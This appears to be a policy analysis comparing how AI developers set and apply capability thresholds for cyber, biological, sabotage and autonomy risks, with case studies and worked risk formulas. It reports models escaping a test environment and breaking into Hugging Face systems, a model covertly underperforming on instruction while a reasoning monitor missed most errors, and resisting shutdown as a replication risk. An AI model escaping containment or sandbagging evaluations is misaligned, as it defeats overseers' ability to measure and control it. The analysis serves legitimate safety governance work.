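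Google has a different gap, the lack of a Critical level for stealth alone. Its Critical levels in this area measure automated research, so a model that became extremely good at deception but remained poor at research would stay at the Tracked level, which Google associates with significant but not severe harm. Google could still require monitoring if it judged the remaining risk unacceptable.

Anthropic's threshold depends on both what the model can do and where the company uses it. A model that answers questions about cooking may have no opportunity for serious sabotage. If Anthropic gives the same model access to the code that trains its successors, the model could cross the threshold without becoming more capable. Anthropic expects this to matter mainly inside AI companies in the near term, since a model there could influence its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety.

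A model can meet the threshold without showing any tendency to commit sabotage. Anthropic asks whether the model could commit sabotage if someone directed it towards that goal, deliberately or by accident, and considers its actual tendencies when assessing the remaining risk. Google similarly accepts a model at its Tracked level if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. A low threshold here may therefore show only that a company wants to examine the risk closely, since it can still accept the model afterwards.

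### Acting alone for long periods

None of the four developers has a firm threshold based only on a model's ability to act independently for long periods. OpenAI's main policy lists "Long-range Autonomy" as a topic for research. A model with this ability could carry out every step of a seriously harmful plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, even if it had to trick people. OpenAI lists replication separately, as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and obtain money or computing power while committing crimes that together cause severe harm.

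Meta also treats replication and escape from containment as emerging risks that need better tests, and it similarly treats AI that controls machines such as drone swarms. One possible early test is whether a model can fly a simulated drone into a house from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model can't, Meta may conclude that it couldn't carry out a much more complicated attack.

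Google considers a model's ability to act independently as part of its other assessments. Anthropic includes a "moderate" ability to act independently in its sabotage threshold, but it no longer has a threshold for replication alone.

These omissions are poor evidence that the companies would tolerate a model escaping. OpenAI and Meta both say they don't yet understand the threat well enough to set a firm threshold. A model would also probably need to evade monitoring or break into computers before it could spread, so other thresholds may apply first. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes OpenAI's plans for safer research environments, more monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research. OpenAI made these plans in response to Astra's cyber abilities and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but all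 of them would also help against a model that acted on its own.

### Why tolerance is hardest to infer here

None of the developers attaches a death toll or a probability to its thresholds for automated research or loss of control. OpenAI's governance framework sets a general minimum severity of harm, but its loss-of-control tiers describe only what a model can do. Meta looks for failed controls instead of listing final harms, because many of those harms may be impossible to foresee and many routes to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls.

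This is a reasonable way to design a warning system, but it leaves out the severity of the harm, which is half of what an outsider needs to know. For a biological weapon, someone can at least estimate how many people an attack might kill. If a company loses the ability to monitor a model, the result could range from a few corrupted files to the end of human control over AI. Anthropic's phrase "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" is more specific about the harm, but "substantially" could mean a rise from 1 to 2 per cent or from 1 to 20 per cent.

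Thresholds for automated AI research are even harder to interpret because the danger comes largely from other hazards arriving sooner. Anthropic expects that fast enough progress could very quickly lead to all the other threats it considers. The harm then depends on how much time people need to prepare. If a company takes six weeks to test each new generation of models and a new generation arrives every 20 weeks, it has 14 weeks to spare. If models arrive twice as fast, it has four. If they arrive five times as fast, the next generation arrives two weeks before the tests of the last one finish. A company that could test models in two weeks might allow the faster pace without accepting more risk.

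The likelihood of harm also depends on the model's own tendencies, and nobody has a long record of similar models from which to estimate them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely", and calls safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose a model with this flaw would cause a catastrophe unless safeguards stopped it. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and safeguards work 60 per cent of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8 per cent. If it means 0.1 per cent and safeguards work 70 per cent of the time, the chance is 0.03 per cent. Both estimates are consistent with Anthropic's wording, but the first is about 27 times the second.

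## Checking the written thresholds against decisions on real models

A company's operating point, the level of model ability at which it acts in practice, depends on both the threshold's wording and how sure the company needs to be that a model has crossed it. A company that adds safeguards as soon as it can't rule out a crossing may act well below its written threshold.

### What "cannot rule out" does to a threshold

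Suppose two companies set a threshold at 100 points on an ability scale, and their tests have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One company acts only when it is 95 per cent confident that a model is above the threshold, which requires a score of 100 + 1.645 × 10, or about 116. The other acts unless it is 95 per cent confident that the model is below the threshold, so it acts at about 84. If models gain four points a month, the second company acts about eight months earlier.

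Better tests narrow this gap. With an error of 5 points, the two companies would act at about 108 and 92. The cautious company would then let its models gain another eight points before acting, though it would be no more willing to accept risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that scoring rules also move the operating point. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.) OpenAI gave Astra four tests of the laboratory skills a novice would need for a known biological weapon. On one test, about knowledge people normally pick up through practice, Astra scored 63 per cent, below OpenAI's mark of 80. But Astra had refused many questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90. This rule increased the number of tests on which Astra passed the mark from two to three.

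OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative. It still treated Astra as High "precautionarily", and says laboratory studies might eventually overturn the rating. A company that wanted proof before assigning the rating could have waited, given the same scores.

### The first crossings

Anthropic took the first precaution of this kind. It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, and gentic.news reports that it did so for Claude Opus 4 despite uncertainty about whether the model had crossed the threshold. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High for biology after warning in June that such a model was coming.

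OpenAI says it first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. This was probably GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model from that month, since AI Productivity traces OpenAI's later cyber safeguards to that model. Meta's first two cases come from its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) and *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Date | Company and model | Hazard and level | Basis for the decision | What the company did |
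|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological, ASL-3 protections | Uncertain whether the model had crossed | Switched on stronger security and release safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biological, High | Rated High | Released it, after preparing safeguards since June |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, probably GPT-5.3 Codex | Cyber, High | Treated as High | Released it with new cyber safeguards |
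| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Biological and chemical, High | Could not rule out High | Released it inside the Meta AI assistant, with refusals and monitoring |
| July 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Cyber, High | Could not rule out High | Released it to outside developers too, with further safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Could not rule out Critical; confirmed on September 1 | Paused some work, then released it with limited cyber access |

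At least four of these six decisions began with doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold, so the written thresholds tend to overstate how capable a model must be before these companies respond. In Meta's July report, "reaching" High includes cases where Meta couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level.

Meta's cyber decision shows how low an operating point can be. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 93 per cent of the puzzles in Cybench, a set of fairly self-contained hacking challenges, and a good score on such puzzles is enough under Meta's rules for a provisional High rating. But on CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-step attacks, it succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 17 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Even GPT-5.4, one of the first models to carry OpenAI's High cyber safeguards, averaged 11 per cent on an earlier version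 of the test.

This suggests that Meta acts at a lower level of cyber capability than OpenAI does. However, Meta may have been cautious partly because it was opening the model for the first time to outside developers, who would use it with their own tools and software.

Meta looks less cautious about how its models behave. In April it released Muse Spark, which scored 47.7 per cent on a test of misaligned behaviour in agents. If this is the test in Meta's framework, the limit is 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 per cent in July, but the April release shows that Meta was prepared to accept the higher score in a model that worked only inside its own assistant.

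### The Astra case

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI models other than Astra escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had already begun tightening security in its research environments when it received new test results for Astra. On the evening of August 6, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day.

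OpenAI moved Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, encrypted the model's weights, and paused only the internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

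The break-in, rather than OpenAI's adherence to its threshold, explains a good part of the slowdown. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face incident, and Fortune (2026) reported that the release slipped by weeks because everything stopped after it. The finding about Astra had a narrower effect that is easier to identify. OpenAI already monitored training and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools, and after August 7 it extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

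OpenAI also applies a "cannot rule out" rule to individual alarms. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI accepts that this rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

Before confirming the Critical rating on September 1, OpenAI tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, while human experts watched but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections and told Astra to try the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. In a separate test meant to involve known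 flaws, it also used two that were previously unknown.

This is impressive, but the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", not two. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, reports that Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges classed as hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class. According to the system card, Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited these results as a reason to rate Astra only High, but rated it Critical. Its operating point was therefore somewhat lower than a literal reading of the threshold, even after the doubt had supposedly gone.

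OpenAI released Astra two days later. The decision shows that Critical is where OpenAI demands its strongest safeguards, and that it will release a model at that level once it considers those safeguards good enough. The threshold therefore doesn't mark the most dangerous ability OpenAI is willing to sell. Axios had described Critical in December 2025 as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly, and many readers of the framework probably assumed the same.

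OpenAI has put substantial safeguards on Astra. The model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other systems monitor the model's internal activity for signs of dangerous output and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI also reserves much of Astra's cyber ability for vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. On tasks that required writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

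OpenAI also accepted the risk that Astra could hide its abilities during testing. When staff told Astra to do badly on a test and conceal it, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes on one set of questions. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra made these mistakes under instruction, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it behaves better than its predecessor. But every finding that Astra falls below a threshold depends partly on the assumption that it did not deliberately underperform.

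On December 1, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, published outside evidence on the cyber rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 completed runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, in about five hours according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

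GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. The boundary between High and Critical therefore matches a real difference in what the models can do, and the institute thinks the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. But Zero Energy is a single, undefended network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are evidence about inherent risk but don't show how much risk remains in the version customers use.

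### Similar models at different companies

If two companies have equally capable models at about the same time, differences in how they treat those models should reveal more about their risk tolerances than differences in how they word their thresholds. The AI Security Institute tested an early pair of such models in spring 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, and the institute reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found the two models similar in cyber ability.

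OpenAI released GPT-5.5, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Someone who had read only the companies' policies would have predicted the opposite, because only OpenAI's has a cyber threshold.

The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview came first, when attackers had no equivalent, so its marginal risk was higher. OpenAI had also been running safeguards since February for models it rated High in cyber capability, while Anthropic didn't offer a widely available model of this class until it had classifiers to screen cyber requests. Safeguard readiness could explain the difference between the companies just as well as risk tolerance.

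Two later pairs of models can be compared on all three hazards. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on September 1, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

| Hazard | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | 5.1: crossed | GPT-6: High, as a precaution |
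| Novel biological and chemical weapons | 5.1 and 5.2: not crossed | GPT-6: not Critical |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in the scaling policy | Both: Critical |
| Automated AI research | 5.2: not crossed | GPT-6: below High |

Anthropic and OpenAI control access to cyber capabilities in nearly the same way. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between ordinary Astra and Daybreak Blue.

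The companies differed more in what they did internally. OpenAI paused training and internal work. Anthropic told Axios in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, although Axios had also reported that Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during evaluations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's guardrails were good enough or it was willing to run more risk during development. The institute's December results don't help, because the institute hadn't yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

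### Where the benefit of the doubt runs out

In biology, both companies give much more weight to doubt at their lower threshold than at their higher one. Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1, which covers known weapons, and its higher one CB-2, which covers novel weapons. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

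That is close to admitting that Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing. In 2025 uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to switch on stronger protections for Opus 4, but in 2026 it did not lead the company to declare CB-2 crossed. The practical difference may be small, because gentic.news reports that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5 anyway. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85 per cent. Anthropic wanted to stop refusing harmless questions, and it kept the restrictions on areas such as virology and toxicology. A company can therefore change its safeguards considerably without changing the threshold or the rating.

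OpenAI made a similar choice about Astra. It ran four tests of the skills needed to design a novel biological agent, and Astra scored below the mark OpenAI had set for each. On one, which involved predicting how changes to the outer shell of a harmless virus would affect its assembly, Astra scored 0.53 against a mark of 0.60. On another, about how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the best score was 0.45 against a mark of 0.75. OpenAI set these marks provisionally after consulting 14 outside experts, and concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical. It didn't claim to have ruled out Critical, though it had applied that standard to Astra's cyber ability a month earlier.

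*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes part of Anthropic's evidence for Mythos 5.2, a test in which teams of experts had 16 hours to complete one of two research tasks with the model's help. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. With eight-hour days, 15 days is 120 hours, which implies that the teams worked 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

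A sevenfold gain in speed would presumably cross Meta's written threshold for novel agents if it carried over to weapons work. It doesn't cross Anthropic's, because a model with poor scientific judgement can't replace a world-leading specialist.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but objects to the method. The scores go up a little with each model, and Anthropic decides that they haven't gone up enough, but nobody outside the company knows what score would be enough. He expects a sudden jump at some point, when someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that these tests would reveal it in advance. The objection seems sound, because without a stated score outsiders can't tell whether a model is far below the threshold or just below it.

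Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's judgement on automated research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just short of Anthropic's threshold, a doubling, but Anthropic couldn't rule out a crossing if it had to. METR estimated the speedup in research, though, and the models may not be improving by the same factor. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, but that statement was based on future models, so it doesn't contradict the judgement on Mythos 5.2.

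Astra fixed 78 per cent of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours or days. OpenAI places that score below its threshold for High, so it has less to explain here.

### Comparing the safeguards on released models

Ratings matter less if the safeguards behind them differ. BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology requests, allows a rough comparison of those safeguards. Meta's framework gives an 80 per cent rate of safe responses on BioTIER as an example of what it requires. Meta ran the test on its own model and on rivals' models in July, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran it on OpenAI's newer models.

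| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 97.7% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | Meta |

By Meta's standard, Astra would pass narrowly and the two earlier OpenAI models would fail. But OpenAI has less reason to worry about single answers, because it believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, which gives it time to notice the pattern and ban the account. BioTIER doesn't measure the effect of this monitoring and banning. Meta also tested its rivals' models through their developer interfaces, where some protections may not apply.

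Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only Google model in the comparison, scored 45 per cent on a test of practical virology, against 52 per cent for Muse Spark 1.1. It scored slightly higher than Muse Spark 1.1 on a test about human pathogens. Meta would probably have had trouble ruling out a High rating for a model with those scores. Google's alerts can't show whether Google was less cautious than Meta, because they are only early warnings, whereas Meta must respond to a High rating with safeguards.

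Claude is missing from Meta's biology scores because it refused so many of the questions that Meta couldn't measure its knowledge of biology. Stronger safeguards make it harder for outsiders to check whether a company's model has crossed the threshold that called for them.

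## Working out the tolerated risk from a threshold

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He looked at how many deaths society already tolerated from activities such as flying, skiing and generating electricity, rather than asking people. He assumed that trial and error had brought each activity to a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit, and concluded that people accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they choose as from comparable ones they can't avoid. Economists call this method revealed preference, and inferring an AI company's risk tolerance from its thresholds is an application of it.

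The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues objected in 1978 that people may tolerate a risk without finding it acceptable, because they don't know about it or have no affordable way to avoid it. When the psychologists asked people directly, many wanted common technologies to be less risky. People also judged a hazard partly by how much they dreaded it and how unfamiliar it was, so expected deaths were a poor guide to what they would accept.

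Defenders of this kind of calculation reply that the fault lies with the people who misuse it. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* makes this argument about a closely related method, which Americans have used to evaluate things such as gas terminals and food colouring. The reply works better for a company than for a whole society, because a few executives deliberately chose each capability threshold and could have chosen another. But the objection still means that an outsider can at best recover the risk a company was willing to run, which may be more than the public would accept.

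Medicine provides a more exact precedent. A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient has a disease must decide how likely the disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Let *q* be the probability of disease, *B* the net benefit of treating someone who has it, and *H* the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if *q* × *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *H*, and the two sides are equal when

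*q* = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*).

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat at any probability of disease above 10 per cent. Conversely, if a doctor consistently starts treating at 10 per cent, an observer can infer that the doctor is acting as if the benefit were nine times the harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended this reasoning to tests that carry risks of their own. It derived one probability at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing.

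The same formula helps to interpret a company's decision to act because it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. If the company adds safeguards whenever the chance of a crossing is at least 5 per cent, it behaves as if missing a dangerous model were 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. Waiting until it is 95 per cent sure implies the reverse ratio.

### From uplift to expected deaths

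Suppose attackers make *n* serious attempts a year to kill large numbers of people, and each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding without the new model. If a success kills *D* people on average, expected deaths are *n* × *p* × *D* a year. The model multiplies the chance of success by *u*, its uplift, so expected deaths rise to *n* × *p* × *u* × *D*. The risk that the model adds is the difference:

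*R* = *n* × *p* × (*u* − 1) × *D*.

A model that makes no difference has an uplift of 1, so it adds nothing.

If the company tolerates at most *T* added deaths a year, it should put its threshold at the uplift where *R* reaches *T*. An outsider who knows that uplift and the other three quantities can then calculate *T*. Rearranging the formula gives the threshold that a company with a given tolerance would choose:

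*u* = 1 + *T* / (*n* × *p* × *D*).

To work out the company's tolerance, the outsider has to use the values of *n*, *p* and *D* that the company believed when it set the threshold. The true values give the risk the company is actually running, which may be much higher or lower than the risk it agreed to.

The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a useful model may encourage more people to try. If the model multiplies the number of attempts by *v*, the term (*u* − 1) becomes (*u* × *v* − 1). A model that triples the chance of success and doubles the number of attempts leads to six times as many successful attacks, which adds five times the baseline risk. Tripling the chance of success alone would add twice the baseline risk.

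Uplift is a poor measure for novel weapons or an AI system escaping control, because the chance of success without the model may be close to zero. If the probability rises from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, the uplift is 1,000, but the added probability is only about 1 in a million. For these hazards, it is better to replace *p* × (*u* − 1) with a direct estimate of the increase in probability. That estimate is very hard to make because nobody has a record of past cases.

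Finally, *R* combines likelihood and severity in one number, so a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million both come to 100 expected deaths. A company that especially fears civilisation-scale disasters might accept the first and refuse the second, and its tolerance would then differ from one hazard to another.

### Costs and safety margins

A company may have no fixed limit on deaths and instead add safeguards when they seem worth the cost. Suppose the safeguards would remove a share *m* of the added risk *R* and cost *K*, in the same units. They are worthwhile when *m* × *R* exceeds *K*, so the company should place its threshold where *R* equals *K*/*m*.

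Comparing deaths with dollars requires a value for preventing a death. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a US government figure of about $8.75 million. At that value, safeguards that cost $350 million a year must prevent 40 expected deaths a year to justify their cost. If they remove 80 per cent of the risk, the company should adopt them when the model adds 50 expected deaths a year (40/0.8). If they remove only 40 per cent, it should wait until the model adds 100. A company whose safeguards are half as effective therefore has a threshold twice as high, even if it places the same value on preventing a death.

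This calculation assumes that the company counts every death as a full cost to itself. If it counted only a tenth of the harm, perhaps because it expected to pay only a tenth of the damages, the threshold would rise from 50 deaths to 500. An outsider can't tell from the threshold alone whether the company has expensive safeguards, ineffective ones or little concern for the victims.

Under either rule, the company accepts the most risk just before a model reaches the threshold. In the example with 80 per cent effective safeguards, a model just below the threshold adds nearly 50 expected deaths a year, while one just above it adds about 10 once the safeguards are running. As models improve, the remaining risk rises back to 50 when the risk without safeguards reaches 250. A company that adds no further safeguards before then may be accepting as much risk as it did just below the threshold.

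A safety margin makes a company look less tolerant of risk than it is. Suppose a company would accept 500 added deaths a year but fears that its estimates could be too low by a factor of five. It would put its threshold where it estimates 100 deaths. An outsider who calculated 100 from the threshold would need to know the size of the margin to recover the limit of 500. OpenAI doesn't say how large its margin is.

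### A worked biological example

The following inputs are invented. Suppose attackers make two serious attempts a year (*n* = 2), each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success without the model (*p* = 0.005), and a success kills 10,000 people. The baseline is 100 expected deaths a year. If the company acts when a model triples the chance of success, it tolerates

2 × 0.005 × (3 − 1) × 10,000 = 200 added deaths a year.

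Suppose two companies each tolerate 100 added deaths a year and agree about the number of attempts and their chance of success. The first expects a successful attack to kill 10,000 people, and the second expects it to kill 1,000. The first company should act at an uplift of 1 + 100/100 = 2, and the second at 1 + 100/10 = 11. These thresholds differ only because the companies disagree about how deadly an attack would be, but someone comparing the thresholds alone would think the second company tolerates far more risk.

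The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Quantity | Low | Example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, *n* | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model, *p* | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Deaths per success, *D* | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Added deaths a year at an uplift of 3 | 0.4 | 200 | 400,000 |

The highest answer is a million times the lowest. None of these values is absurd, since an attack with a non-contagious agent might kill 1,000 people and a pandemic could easily kill a million.

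The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once, so a factor of a million overstates the uncertainty. If each range in the table covers 90 per cent of the plausible values, and the inputs are independent with normally distributed logarithms, the 90 per cent range for the answer is about 6 to 28,000 deaths, still a factor of nearly 5,000. About two-thirds of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number of deaths per success, so an outsider would learn more from a company's assumptions about that number than from a better estimate of *n* or *p*.

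### Putting measured uplift into the formula

Companies rarely publish the value of *u* at which they would act. Anthropic came close in a trial reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says that participants in its trials of this kind had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift as a sign of significant additional risk, and that the internet group scored 25 per cent.

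Five times 25 per cent is 125 per cent, which is impossible if the maximum score is 100 per cent. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic published neither the scoring rubric nor its reason for choosing five. Anthropic also wrote that its best estimates of how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift "rely on a probabilistic model", but it didn't publish that model, which might have provided some of the beliefs that outsiders now have to guess.

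Anthropic switched on its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 even though the model's measured uplift was 2.53, below the fivefold mark. With the invented baseline of 100 deaths, the fivefold mark corresponds to 400 added deaths a year and the measured uplift to 153. Both figures could be badly wrong, but the first is always about 2.6 times the second because the baseline cancels out. So if the trial measured uplift correctly, Anthropic acted at well under half the risk its mark implied. But it acted because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the mark, so it may have had a higher uplift than 2.53 in mind.

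Writing a plan is much easier than doing the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The novices worked alone, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, but only half could also use AI, namely the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off.

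Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to show much about the true effect, so Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

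In the worked example, an uplift of 1.42 adds 42 deaths a year. An uplift of 2.62 adds 162, and one of 0.74 prevents 26, presumably because using AI wastes the attackers' time. The largest trial of its kind therefore couldn't establish whether mid-2025 models increased this risk. On the core tasks, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A determined attacker may have benefited more. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, and the AI group got further through the steps of most tasks even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate, and models have become much better since August 2025. But the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

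An eight-week trial covers much of the time that most attackers would spend on an attempt of this scale. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and about 8 per cent for a year.

The novices in the laboratory trial could use Claude Opus 4, so the trial offers a second way to interpret Anthropic's decision to protect that model. In the worked example, Anthropic's own planning trial implies 153 added deaths, and the laboratory estimate implies 42. Anthropic made the decision in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, so 153 is the better guide to the risk it was willing to accept. The actual risk from novices was probably closer to 42.

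Specialists could easily have made the same mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent respectively. If a company relied on similar experts when it set its threshold, an outsider who used the trial's results would underestimate the risk the company thought it was accepting.

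Parry and colleagues also found that forecasters didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success. The median forecast was a 0.3 per cent chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. When the forecasters imagined a new trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median rose only to 0.7 per cent.

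One explanation is that novices account for only part of the baseline. Suppose laboratory accidents and skilled attackers contribute 0.2 percentage points, which the model doesn't change, and novices contribute 0.1. Fivefold uplift would then give 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7 per cent. Tenfold uplift would give 1.2 per cent, close to the forecasters' median of 1.3 per cent when they imagined the share of participants who succeed rising from 5 to 50 per cent. Someone who applied the fivefold uplift to the whole baseline would overestimate the added risk, and therefore the company's tolerance, by a factor of three.

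### Published estimates of biological risk

Righetti's report comes closest to a published version of the whole calculation. It concerns individuals or very small groups who build a virus to cause an epidemic. The model starts with the number of people who have enough money and education to attempt this. It multiplies that number by the share who could succeed in a laboratory, the share who could get past practical obstacles such as the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and the number of people such an epidemic would kill.

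Righetti then asks what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can build an influenza virus within three months from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. In the second, a panel rates the attack plans that such graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. No developer has adopted these tests as its threshold, but together they are fairly close to what OpenAI and Anthropic describe at their lower biological levels.

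The number of people able to build and release a virus rises elevenfold in this scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to 1.05 per cent. The risk rises less because Righetti assumes that trained biologists are more likely than other graduates to attempt an attack, and many of them were already capable without AI. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, although the 90 per cent range for the second figure is about 1,200 to 305,000.

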